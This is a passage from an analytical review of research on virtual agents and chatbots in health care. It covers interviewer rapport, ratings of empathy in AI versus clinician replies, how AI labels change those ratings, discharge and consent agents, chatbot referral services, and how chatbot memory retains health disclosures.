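The Rapport Agent only listened, whereas a health interviewer also has to ask questions and react to the answers. In *SimSensei Kiosk*, DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) compared three versions of an interview about psychological distress. Human interviewers questioned 120 people face to face. For another 140 people, two operators secretly controlled Ellie, a virtual interviewer, with one choosing what she said and the other her gestures and expressions. Software controlled Ellie for another 91 people. The researchers told everyone who met Ellie that she was automatic.

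Average rapport ratings were 74.4 for the human interviewers, 80.7 for Ellie with hidden operators and 75.4 for automatic Ellie. A 95% interval calculated from the published figures puts automatic Ellie between about 2 points below the human interviewers and 4 points above them. Ratings typically varied by about 10 points between people, so a 2-point shortfall would be small, and a large one is unlikely if the groups were comparable.

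The three groups may not have been comparable. DeVault and colleagues collected them separately over two years and did not assign people at random. The face-to-face group was 72% male with an average age of 46, while the hidden-operator group was 54% male with an average age of 39. Face-to-face ratings also varied less than half as much as ratings of either version of Ellie, which suggests that the groups may have used the questionnaire differently.

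The result also depends on the skill of the human interviewers, whom DeVault and colleagues call "semi-expert". In Yokotani's study, students felt much more rapport with an experienced psychologist than with a simpler virtual agent. A fairly good program may match a moderately skilled interviewer but still fall well short of an expert.

Ellie did better than the human interviewers when people secretly controlled her. DeVault and colleagues suggest this was because participants were more comfortable talking to what they thought was a computer. If so, the automatic Ellie should have had the same advantage, but she may have lost it by responding less skilfully. Participants found her a worse listener than the operator-controlled version (3.56 against 4.10 out of 5), the only significant difference among nine questions about how well she achieved her designers' goals.

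The software chose from about 100 fixed lines using simple cues. When someone answered in less than four seconds, Ellie might ask them to say more, and when the words in an answer were mostly negative, she might say "I'm sorry". The operators could make her say "wow", but the designers left it out of the automatic version because deciding when to be surprised required too much understanding of the story.

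People were equally willing to share information with both versions of Ellie (4.03 with operators and 4.07 without), even though they felt more rapport with the operator-controlled one. A moderate gain in rapport therefore doesn't necessarily make people more open.

### Interviewers that talk about themselves

People also build rapport by sharing experiences, which a program can imitate by talking about itself as a program or by inventing a human past. Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, mostly avoided the second approach by having their interviewer talk about itself as a programmed agent. They assigned 171 people to interviewers that differed in how much they revealed about themselves and how realistically they moved, and some interviewers had only a voice. People disclosed more information of moderate intimacy when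 the interviewer moved realistically and revealed a lot about itself, although their questionnaire answers were partly contradictory.

Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, used GPT-4o to ask people about a career worry and then create characters who had faced a similar problem. Someone worried about getting into AI research might talk to a fictional 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to find a research job. Among the 170 people in the analysis, these characters received higher rapport ratings than a chatbot without a character, especially for personal relevance.

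People in that group chose their character from five profiles and the others had no choice, so part of the benefit may have come from choosing. Oh and colleagues also had no human comparison. In health care, a program that claims to have recovered from a patient's illness could lose the patient's trust once the patient remembers the story is false.

### Doctors' and chatbots' written answers

Unlike the Rapport Agent, language models can respond to the content of a story. In most studies of how empathetic their responses seem, judges read a patient's question and rate written answers from a doctor and a chatbot, rather than having a conversation with either. The ratings therefore measure how empathetic an answer seems to readers, not the kind of empathy that students showed DIANA.

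Ayers and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known of these studies. They took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit, a public internet forum, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Licensed clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

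The physicians were answering strangers for free on a public forum, so their replies may be a poor guide to how they treat their own patients. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer answers tend to receive higher compassion ratings. In a study by Soroudi and colleagues (2024), medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathetic than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from the staff's. Doctors could write longer replies too if they had the time.

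*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies. Thirteen favoured AI, and the other two both concerned dermatology. Across the 13 studies with usable data, the pooled standardised difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). At that difference, a randomly chosen AI answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 73% of the time.

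Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with untested methods, often a single question. The other study, by Maida and colleagues (2024), used an established ten-question scale scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists, which suggests the advantage can be small when raters have to consider several aspects of empathy. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine.

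Clinicians, students, members of the public or other patients judged the replies in place of the person who had asked the question. Patients are probably better judges than doctors of what another patient would find comforting, but they are reading about someone else's problem. The person who asked might notice that a warm reply did not address their main fear, or might care more about getting an answer quickly.

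Different judges can reach different conclusions about the same answers. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about lupus with rheumatologists' answers, using a scale from 0 to 10. For the English answers, patients rated ChatGPT 1.32 points higher, but doctors saw almost no difference (0.13). For the Chinese answers, doctors saw the larger difference (0.48, against 0.18 for patients). Judges also disagreed in Google's video trial of AMIE. Independent physicians rated the AI as more empathetic than human doctors, but the actors who had talked to it did not.

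### Telling people who wrote the words

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested whether the AI keeps its advantage when readers know the source of each reply. They wrote ten short descriptions of good or bad personal experiences, and 556 people across four experiments compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from humans. The human replies came from five people selected from ten for their compassionate writing in the first two experiments, and from five trained crisis-line volunteers in the other two.

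In the second and third experiments, some readers saw the true source of each reply and others saw no label. The table shows how much higher the AI replies scored on a five-point compassion scale and how often readers thought the AI reply was the better of the two.

| Human writers | AI's lead, source hidden | AI's lead, source named | AI preferred, source hidden | AI preferred, source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
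| Selected for compassion | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Naming the source cut the AI's lead by more than half, but readers still preferred its replies. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the fourth experiment, where all the replies had labels, readers also found the AI's replies more understanding, validating and caring than the volunteers'.

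Each comparison used only five human writers, so it shows little about crisis workers in general. The volunteers had also trained to help people by telephone, where they can use their tone of voice, listen and ask questions. Their written replies did no better than those of the amateurs the researchers had selected. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that the people rating the replies were not the people who needed support.

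In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people replies from an AI or a human, varied the label independently of the actual source, and asked the recipients how heard they felt. As Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise the results, AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were true, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

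Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling replies as human or AI by using AI-generated replies throughout. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings.

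These results are consistent if people respond to both the words and who they think wrote them. In the crisis-line experiment, the AI's words gave it a lead of 0.83 points. True labels reduced that lead by 0.45, either because readers rated the AI lower or because they rated humans higher. If the two effects add together, swapping the labels would have increased the lead to about 1.28, because the labels would then have favored the AI's words. In Yin's experiment, the label's effect was large enough to cancel the advantage of the words.

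Readers therefore tend to rate an AI reply highest when they mistake it for a human's. A clinic that tells patients when an AI wrote a reply can't count on those ratings, so studies that label replies accurately are a better guide to how its patients will feel.

### Does it matter that the empathy is only apparent?

*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* rejects the conclusion, which many people drew from Ayers's study, that chatbots are more empathetic than clinicians. The article accepts that the result might encourage clinicians to communicate better, but maintains that chatbots are "not empathetic, period". On this view, a high rating shows only that a program has produced words that an empathetic person might use.

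The objection is right that ratings can't prove that anything understands or cares about the recipient. They can show that readers find an answer warm or that recipients feel understood, but a person who gives a false impression of concern can also get a high rating. Someone who thinks machines can feel empathy would still need other evidence for it.

Supporters of AI can reply that patients benefit from feeling understood, whatever happens inside the machine. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathetic care improves patients' satisfaction and reduces pain and distress. In the experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, people who disclosed their emotions benefited as much when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought they were talking to a person.

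This reply is reasonable for short-term comfort, but the evidence on pain and distress comes from care given by people. A doctor who understands a patient's worry may also order a different test, explain a treatment more clearly or call back the next day. Some of the benefit researchers attribute to empathy could come from those actions, and a chatbot that only writes kind sentences would not provide that part of the benefit.

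The label experiments also suggest that many people care whether a person wrote the words they read. Ovsyannikova and colleagues consider two explanations for the lower ratings. Readers may have a general prejudice against algorithms, or they may reasonably doubt that a program can care. More experience with good AI could reduce the prejudice but would not give people a reason to drop the doubt.

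### One conversation or many

Gratch and colleagues point out that researchers use "rapport" both for a feeling that arises in a single conversation and for a bond that deepens over time. The ratings of the Rapport Agent and Ellie measure the first kind, and most of the empathy ratings are for a single written reply.

Single-session experiments may favor virtual humans because they compare a stranger with a character that imitates someone more familiar. Gratch and colleagues note that strangers rarely show the warmth and coordination that friends do, whereas designers can program a character to show both from the start. A human clinician could catch up over several visits by getting to know the patient, while the Rapport Agent would follow the same rules at every visit.

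Treatment over weeks also requires what therapists call a working alliance, in which patient and therapist agree on goals and how to reach them, and trust each other enough to continue. Someone can feel a strong connection during one conversation without agreeing to drink less or coming back after a bad week. A good alliance may include disagreement, since a therapist sometimes has to challenge a patient. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI for empathy may come to expect unconditional support, which could reinforce harmful behaviour. Choosing the reply with the highest empathy rating each time could therefore result in poor treatment.

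A language-model agent can refer back to earlier sessions, so it has a better chance of building an alliance than the Rapport Agent did. To find out whether it succeeds, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to an agent or a clinician for several weeks, tell them which they had, and ask them about the alliance at intervals. Researchers would also need to record who dropped out, because patients who felt misunderstood may leave before the last questionnaire.

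## Patients using virtual agents in real care, and what people say they would do

Most people in the laboratory studies were volunteers with little to lose if the conversation went badly. Patients who are leaving hospital or asking for therapy have more at stake and may treat an agent differently. Studies in clinics show how these patients respond, but they seldom include a comparable conversation with a person.

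### A virtual nurse at the bedside

Timothy Bickmore of Northeastern University and doctors at Boston Medical Center built a virtual nurse to prepare patients to go home. Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack write in *Taking the Time to Care* (2009) that a hospital discharge typically takes less than eight minutes, although the average patient leaves with ten medications and several appointments. The hospital had developed a more thorough procedure, but it took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time per patient.

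The virtual nurse appeared on a touch screen that staff wheeled to the bed. She spoke in a synthetic voice and pointed to pages of a booklet listing the patient's own medicines and appointments, while the patient followed along on paper. Patients answered by touching a phrase on the screen, usually a short one such as "OK", "No" or "What?". The designers scripted all the dialogue and avoided speech recognition because wards are noisy and many patients spoke English as a second language. After the session, the system gave a human nurse a list of questions it had not resolved.

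Nineteen patients used the system just before discharge, for an average of 40 minutes. Eight had inadequate health literacy, meaning difficulty reading and following medical instructions. Fourteen of the 19 (74%) said they would rather get their instructions from the virtual nurse than from a doctor or nurse, and three had no preference. In an earlier test, 30 people who were not in hospital played patients, and only 37% preferred the virtual nurse.

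Patients who preferred the virtual nurse most often mentioned the time and information they received. One remarked that "doctors are always in a hurry". These patients were comparing a 40-minute explanation with the hurried ones they remembered. The result doesn't show that they preferred a machine, because a human nurse with 40 minutes might have done just as well.

The preference was also much weaker in a larger trial. Bickmore, Pfeifer and colleagues, in *Usability of Conversational Agents by Patients with Inadequate Health Literacy*, report interim results from 143 patients who used the same virtual nurse. Satisfaction was very high, with 78% giving the top score. But when patients rated their preference from 1 (definitely a doctor or nurse) to 7 (definitely the agent), those with inadequate health literacy averaged 4.50 and the others 4.12, compared with 5.4 in the 19-patient study.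 Averages near the midpoint of 4 could mean that most patients didn't mind either way, or that strong preferences in both directions cancelled out. Another 65 patients assigned to the agent did not complete all the measures, and they may have liked it less.

Neither study measured how much patients disclosed, and a patient who can only touch "Yes" or "No" has little chance to confide. The agent could still prompt someone to tell a doctor more, as when one patient heard the virtual nurse list muscle pain as a possible side effect, recognised the symptom and decided to mention it to the doctor.

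Bickmore and colleagues also tested a virtual exercise adviser with 33 older adults in their homes for two months. The number of conversations per week fell by about 0.3 each week, a decline that a single bedside session could not have shown. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that the agent would keep working with them even if they said something wrong. The 15 people with inadequate health literacy averaged 3.73, and the other 18 averaged 5.61. Some people may worry about how a machine will react to what they tell it. However, this was one of 12 statements, and the hospital trial found no such difference.

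### An agent and a person explaining a consent form

Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow, in *Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients* (2009), compared an agent with people at explaining a consent form for a genetic repository, a store of genetic samples for research. They randomly assigned 29 volunteers to three groups. The agent explained the form to nine volunteers, one of two experienced research assistants explained it to another nine, and eleven read it alone. Nobody had to join a repository. The table shows averages.

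| Measure | Agent | Person | Reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the form | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of signing (1–7) | 6.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Pressure to sign (1–7) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Questions asked | 1.1 | 1.2 | – |

Bickmore and colleagues conclude that agents can do this task as well as or better than humans. People were much more satisfied with the agent than with the two assistants. But they were less satisfied after a human explanation than after reading alone, which suggests that the assistants may have been a weak comparison. The groups were too small to show that people understood the form as well with the agent as with the assistants. A 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 14 percentage points worse with the agent to 20 points better. People with limited health literacy, whom the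 designers most wanted to help, understood little of the form in any condition.

The willingness to sign is harder to count as a success. People who heard the agent understood the form about as well as those who heard a person, but were far more inclined to sign. They may have felt more at ease with the agent or found it more persuasive. A research ethics committee would want to know which before letting an agent recruit people for a real study.

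One participant, a woman of 47, said she could ask the computer to repeat something five times but would ask a person only once, "Because I wouldn't want to seem stupid." This kind of impression management can harm patients, since someone who hides their confusion may take the wrong dose at home. Her remark is good evidence that some people feel this way, but participants as a group asked the agent about as many questions as they asked the assistants. Those with limited literacy seemed to ask the agent more, but the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and Bickmore and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have found the agent harder to understand.

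### A chatbot that refers people for therapy

The largest real-world study is of Limbic Access, a text chatbot with no face. It helps people in England refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme for anxiety and depression. Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared services before and after they introduced the chatbot, and with matched services that did not use it. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, lists the number of referrals in each period.

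| Services | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Matched services | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

The researchers report the first increase as 15%. Dividing the extra referrals by the later total instead of the earlier one gives that figure, which may explain the discrepancy. If the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals.

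The increase was larger in some minority groups. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities overall, by 39% among Asian patients and by 40% among Black patients. Referrals from people who identified as nonbinary rose by 179% in services with the chatbot and fell by 5% in the matched services, according to The Mental Elf. A percentage that large can come from a modest number of people if few had referred themselves before. The chatbot also collected demographic details, so some of the increase could come from better recording if it offered clearer options for gender than the previous forms.

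The comparison services make it unlikely that a national rise in demand explains the whole difference. But the study was observational, and services that adopted the chatbot may also have been advertising more or working harder to reach minorities. Matching services on their earlier number of referrals does not rule this out.

Patients' comments suggested that the chatbot's "human-free nature" was a main reason for the greater diversity, along with better awareness of their need for treatment. This fits the idea that people open up when nobody is judging them at that moment. But an ordinary web form doesn't involve a human either, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain an advantage over a form. The chatbot may also have been easier to use or more encouraging.

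A referral count measures how many people ask for help, not how much each of them discloses, so more referrals do not prove more disclosure. Suppose 100 people refer themselves on a form and mention five symptoms each. If the service then adds a chatbot, and 117 people refer themselves but mention only four symptoms each, referrals have risen by 17% even though each patient discloses less.

A fuller record would not show that patients are franker with a chatbot. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments*, another observational study of Limbic Access, explains that the chatbot asks standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Talking Therapies services do not usually collect these answers at the point of referral, so the service learns more from the chatbot's patients partly because it asks them more. To find out whether they are also franker,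 researchers would have to ask similar patients the same questions in another way and check the answers. Some of the study's authors developed and sell the product, which is another reason for an independent trial.

### Reaching people who avoid clinics

Getting people to ask for help can be valuable even if they tell an agent no more than they would tell a clinician. This was the purpose of SimCoach, an online virtual guide for American service members, veterans and their families. *SimCoach* (Rizzo, Sagae and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey of veterans of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, in which only 23% to 40% of those who screened positive for a mental disorder had sought care. Those who screened positive were also twice as likely as the others to worry about stigma. The designers wanted SimCoach to give such people information and encourage them to see a professional, not to treat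 them.

*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a survey of American adults recruited online, suggests that chatbots attract some people who avoid clinics. Wanting to avoid being labelled mentally ill usually makes people less likely to seek care, but among distressed participants it was the only significant positive predictor of using a chatbot. The effects were small, and the researchers discarded a substantial part of the sample because of careless or hurried answers. This kind of survey can't show whether chatbot users later go to a clinic or use the chatbot to put off going.

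*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* reports on interviews in South Africa with transgender women and men who have sex with men about a chatbot offering support with HIV and mental health. Participants valued its privacy, anonymity and convenience. One liked being able to use it at home instead of going "up and down" to a clinic. Most saw it as an addition to existing services, especially useful in the early stages of a problem. Convenience could increase use even among people who don't fear being judged, so high use is not evidence that privacy attracts users.

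Some health systems now use conversational AI for follow-up. AONL's *Advocate Health uses AI-outreach tool for patients missing follow-up appointments* describes a tool for contacting 15,000 patients who had been in hospital with high blood pressure and then missed an appointment. The tool explained how to measure blood pressure at home and report the result, and it connected people who couldn't do so with a nurse. The health system says that patient surveys were positive, but this is its own account of satisfaction and has no comparison group. People who ignore such a call are also unlikely to answer a survey about it. Blood pressure readings would be easy to verify, so a trial could compare how accurately patients report them to the tool and to a nurse.

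### What people say they would tell a chatbot

Surveys can cover many more conditions than a clinic study. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Each person read two short scenarios, one about a condition that was relatively easy to discuss and one about a more sensitive condition. The two conditions were either both physical or both psychological. For example, a participant might imagine having anaemia and asking a chatbot about the symptoms, or having an eating disorder and asking it to summarise a psychologist's letter.

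Participants then rated how likely they were to share personal information, such as their medical data, with the chatbot. The average was 2.61 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The sensitivity of the condition made no significant difference to this rating. Sensitivity had a tiny effect on people's intention to use the chatbot, which averaged 2.83 for less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for more sensitive ones.

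There was no sign in the survey that people were more willing to tell a chatbot about sensitive conditions, as would be expected if they valued chatbots mainly as a place to confess embarrassing things. But the survey is not a strong test of this. In the scenarios, the person had already visited a doctor or psychologist about the condition, so there was less to gain from avoiding a human. Beets and colleagues also did not ask how willing people would be to tell a clinician the same things, so the chatbot's score of 2.61 could be higher or lower than a doctor's would have been.

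People who saw more benefits in chatbots were more willing to disclose to them, and those who saw more risks were less willing. The link with perceived benefits was about three times as strong as the link with perceived risks (standardised slopes of 0.45 and −0.15). People who had never used a chatbot were less willing than those who had. Willingness may therefore rise as more people try chatbots, although people who already trust them are also more likely to try them.

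Beets and colleagues warn that real decisions may differ from imagined ones. People asked in a survey about sharing "medical data" think about privacy in general and have nothing to gain from saying yes. Someone with a worrying rash at midnight has to describe it to get an answer. They may also reveal things gradually, with each detail seeming minor after the last. A person can sincerely say in a survey that they would not share medical information and still share it when they are worried about a symptom.

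People may also disclose less to a virtual agent than they say they would. It is easy to say in a survey that one would tell a virtual interviewer about heavy drinking, but saying it aloud may be embarrassing. Surveys and usage records also cover different people. If 30 out of 100 people would discuss their health with a chatbot and the other 70 would never open one, a survey will find that most people are unwilling, while the chatbot's records will cover only the 30 and contain many disclosures. Both results are correct, but a clinic that plans to give an agent to every patient also needs to know about the 70 who would not use it.

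### Soldiers who watched an avatar

*Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (Ozel, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes Molhim, an Arabic-speaking virtual human built for the Saudi Ministry of Defense to screen soldiers for PTSD. Molhim appears as a lifelike man in traditional Saudi dress, and is much closer to the virtual interviewers of earlier studies than a text chatbot is. A language model writes his replies, and a separate set of rules limits which stage of the interview can come next. The system also analyses one webcam image per turn for signs of emotion, and uses the result only to adjust the reply.

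Molhim would first greet a soldier and ask about safety. The avatar might put the soldier at ease before a standard PTSD questionnaire appears on the screen, but the software would calculate the score only from the questionnaire answers. Open conversation about the soldier's experiences would come afterwards.

Ten soldiers watched a therapist demonstrate Molhim instead of talking to it themselves, a precaution to avoid distressing them. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.20 for feeling that it was safe and non-judgmental, 3.80 for their comfort while watching, and 3.80 for whether some soldiers might find it helpful. Two reported some discomfort. The therapist saw signs of distress in two sessions and no inappropriate replies in any.

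Ozel and colleagues suggest that the ratings for respect and safety are consistent with a design that encourages disclosure, but the soldiers only watched a therapist operate the avatar and disclosed nothing themselves, so their ratings don't support that conclusion. Telling an avatar about one's own nightmares is quite different, particularly for a soldier who wonders who will see the answers. Some soldiers may also have been polite about their employer's project, since the study took place in a ministry health centre and most of the researchers worked for the ministry. The evaluation does support a trial in which soldiers use the system themselves, with a clinician available.

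### When somebody keeps the conversation

SimSensei's participants were less afraid when they thought no human was listening, and the researchers had promised them anonymity, which few real services can do. The virtual nurse in Boston passed unresolved questions to human staff, and *Virtual Patient Advocate to Reduce Ambulatory Adverse Drug Events* (2011), a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a later version linked to the hospital's electronic records. Limbic Access attaches patients' answers to their referral. In the Boston clinic trial of AMIE, a physician watched every conversation.

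Commercial chatbots can keep what a user says for later conversations. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. They classified the conversations with a language model, and two people who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 94% of them.

By this count, 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health information, but the definition was broad. About 40% of these conversations fell into a category for details such as age or occupation that gave context to a health question, and many others concerned diet, exercise or sleep. Stigmatised matters, such as mental illness, sexually transmitted infections or drug use, were the main topic in 8% of the conversations containing health information. That is about 1.7% of all conversations, but still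 roughly 3,100 of them. All the conversations came from people who had agreed to share their records, and people with the most sensitive records may have declined.

Zaman and Hoque also analysed 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about 766 of these users. In 95.36% of cases, the user's preceding message contained no recognisable request to remember anything. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for spelling mistakes. They may have missed requests worded differently, but most entries were clearly automatic. Some entries recorded a passing complaint as a lasting fact about the person, such as a cough as a persistent symptom.

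Zaman and Hoque classify 41% of the memory entries as health disclosures, which overstates how much sensitive information ChatGPT kept. Their model gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries the lowest risk score, meaning no privacy risk, so at least 1,608 of the 2,899 health entries must have received that score. Only 260 entries mainly concerned symptoms or stigmatised conditions. The audit covers ChatGPT's memory up to February 2026, and OpenAI has since announced a new design that builds memory in the background from many conversations.

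These records show that people do tell a chatbot about their health. Zaman and Hoque did not ask users what they thought the chatbot would save, or vary what users were told about it, so it is unclear whether people would have said less if they had known. Some users may have known about the chatbot's memory and welcomed it, since they would not have to explain a chronic illness again.

Older survey research suggests how a notice about storage might affect disclosure. People answered more honestly when they could seal their answers in an envelope, even though somebody would read them later, and soldiers reported fewer symptoms on the official form than on an anonymous one. A likely explanation is that people care more about who will read their answers, and what that reader can do, than about whether the answers are kept. If so, a patient may not mind a researcher reading a transcript next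 year, but may mind an employer, an insurer or their own doctor reading it next week. Neither study involved a virtual agent, whose memory of earlier sessions could itself make patients more guarded.

Molhim has a private mode that keeps nothing after the session. That could make soldiers franker, but they would have to repeat their answers to a person to get treatment. A compromise would be to let patients talk privately first and then choose what to send to a clinician. The clinician might receive less than the patient told the agent, but the patient would know who would read it.
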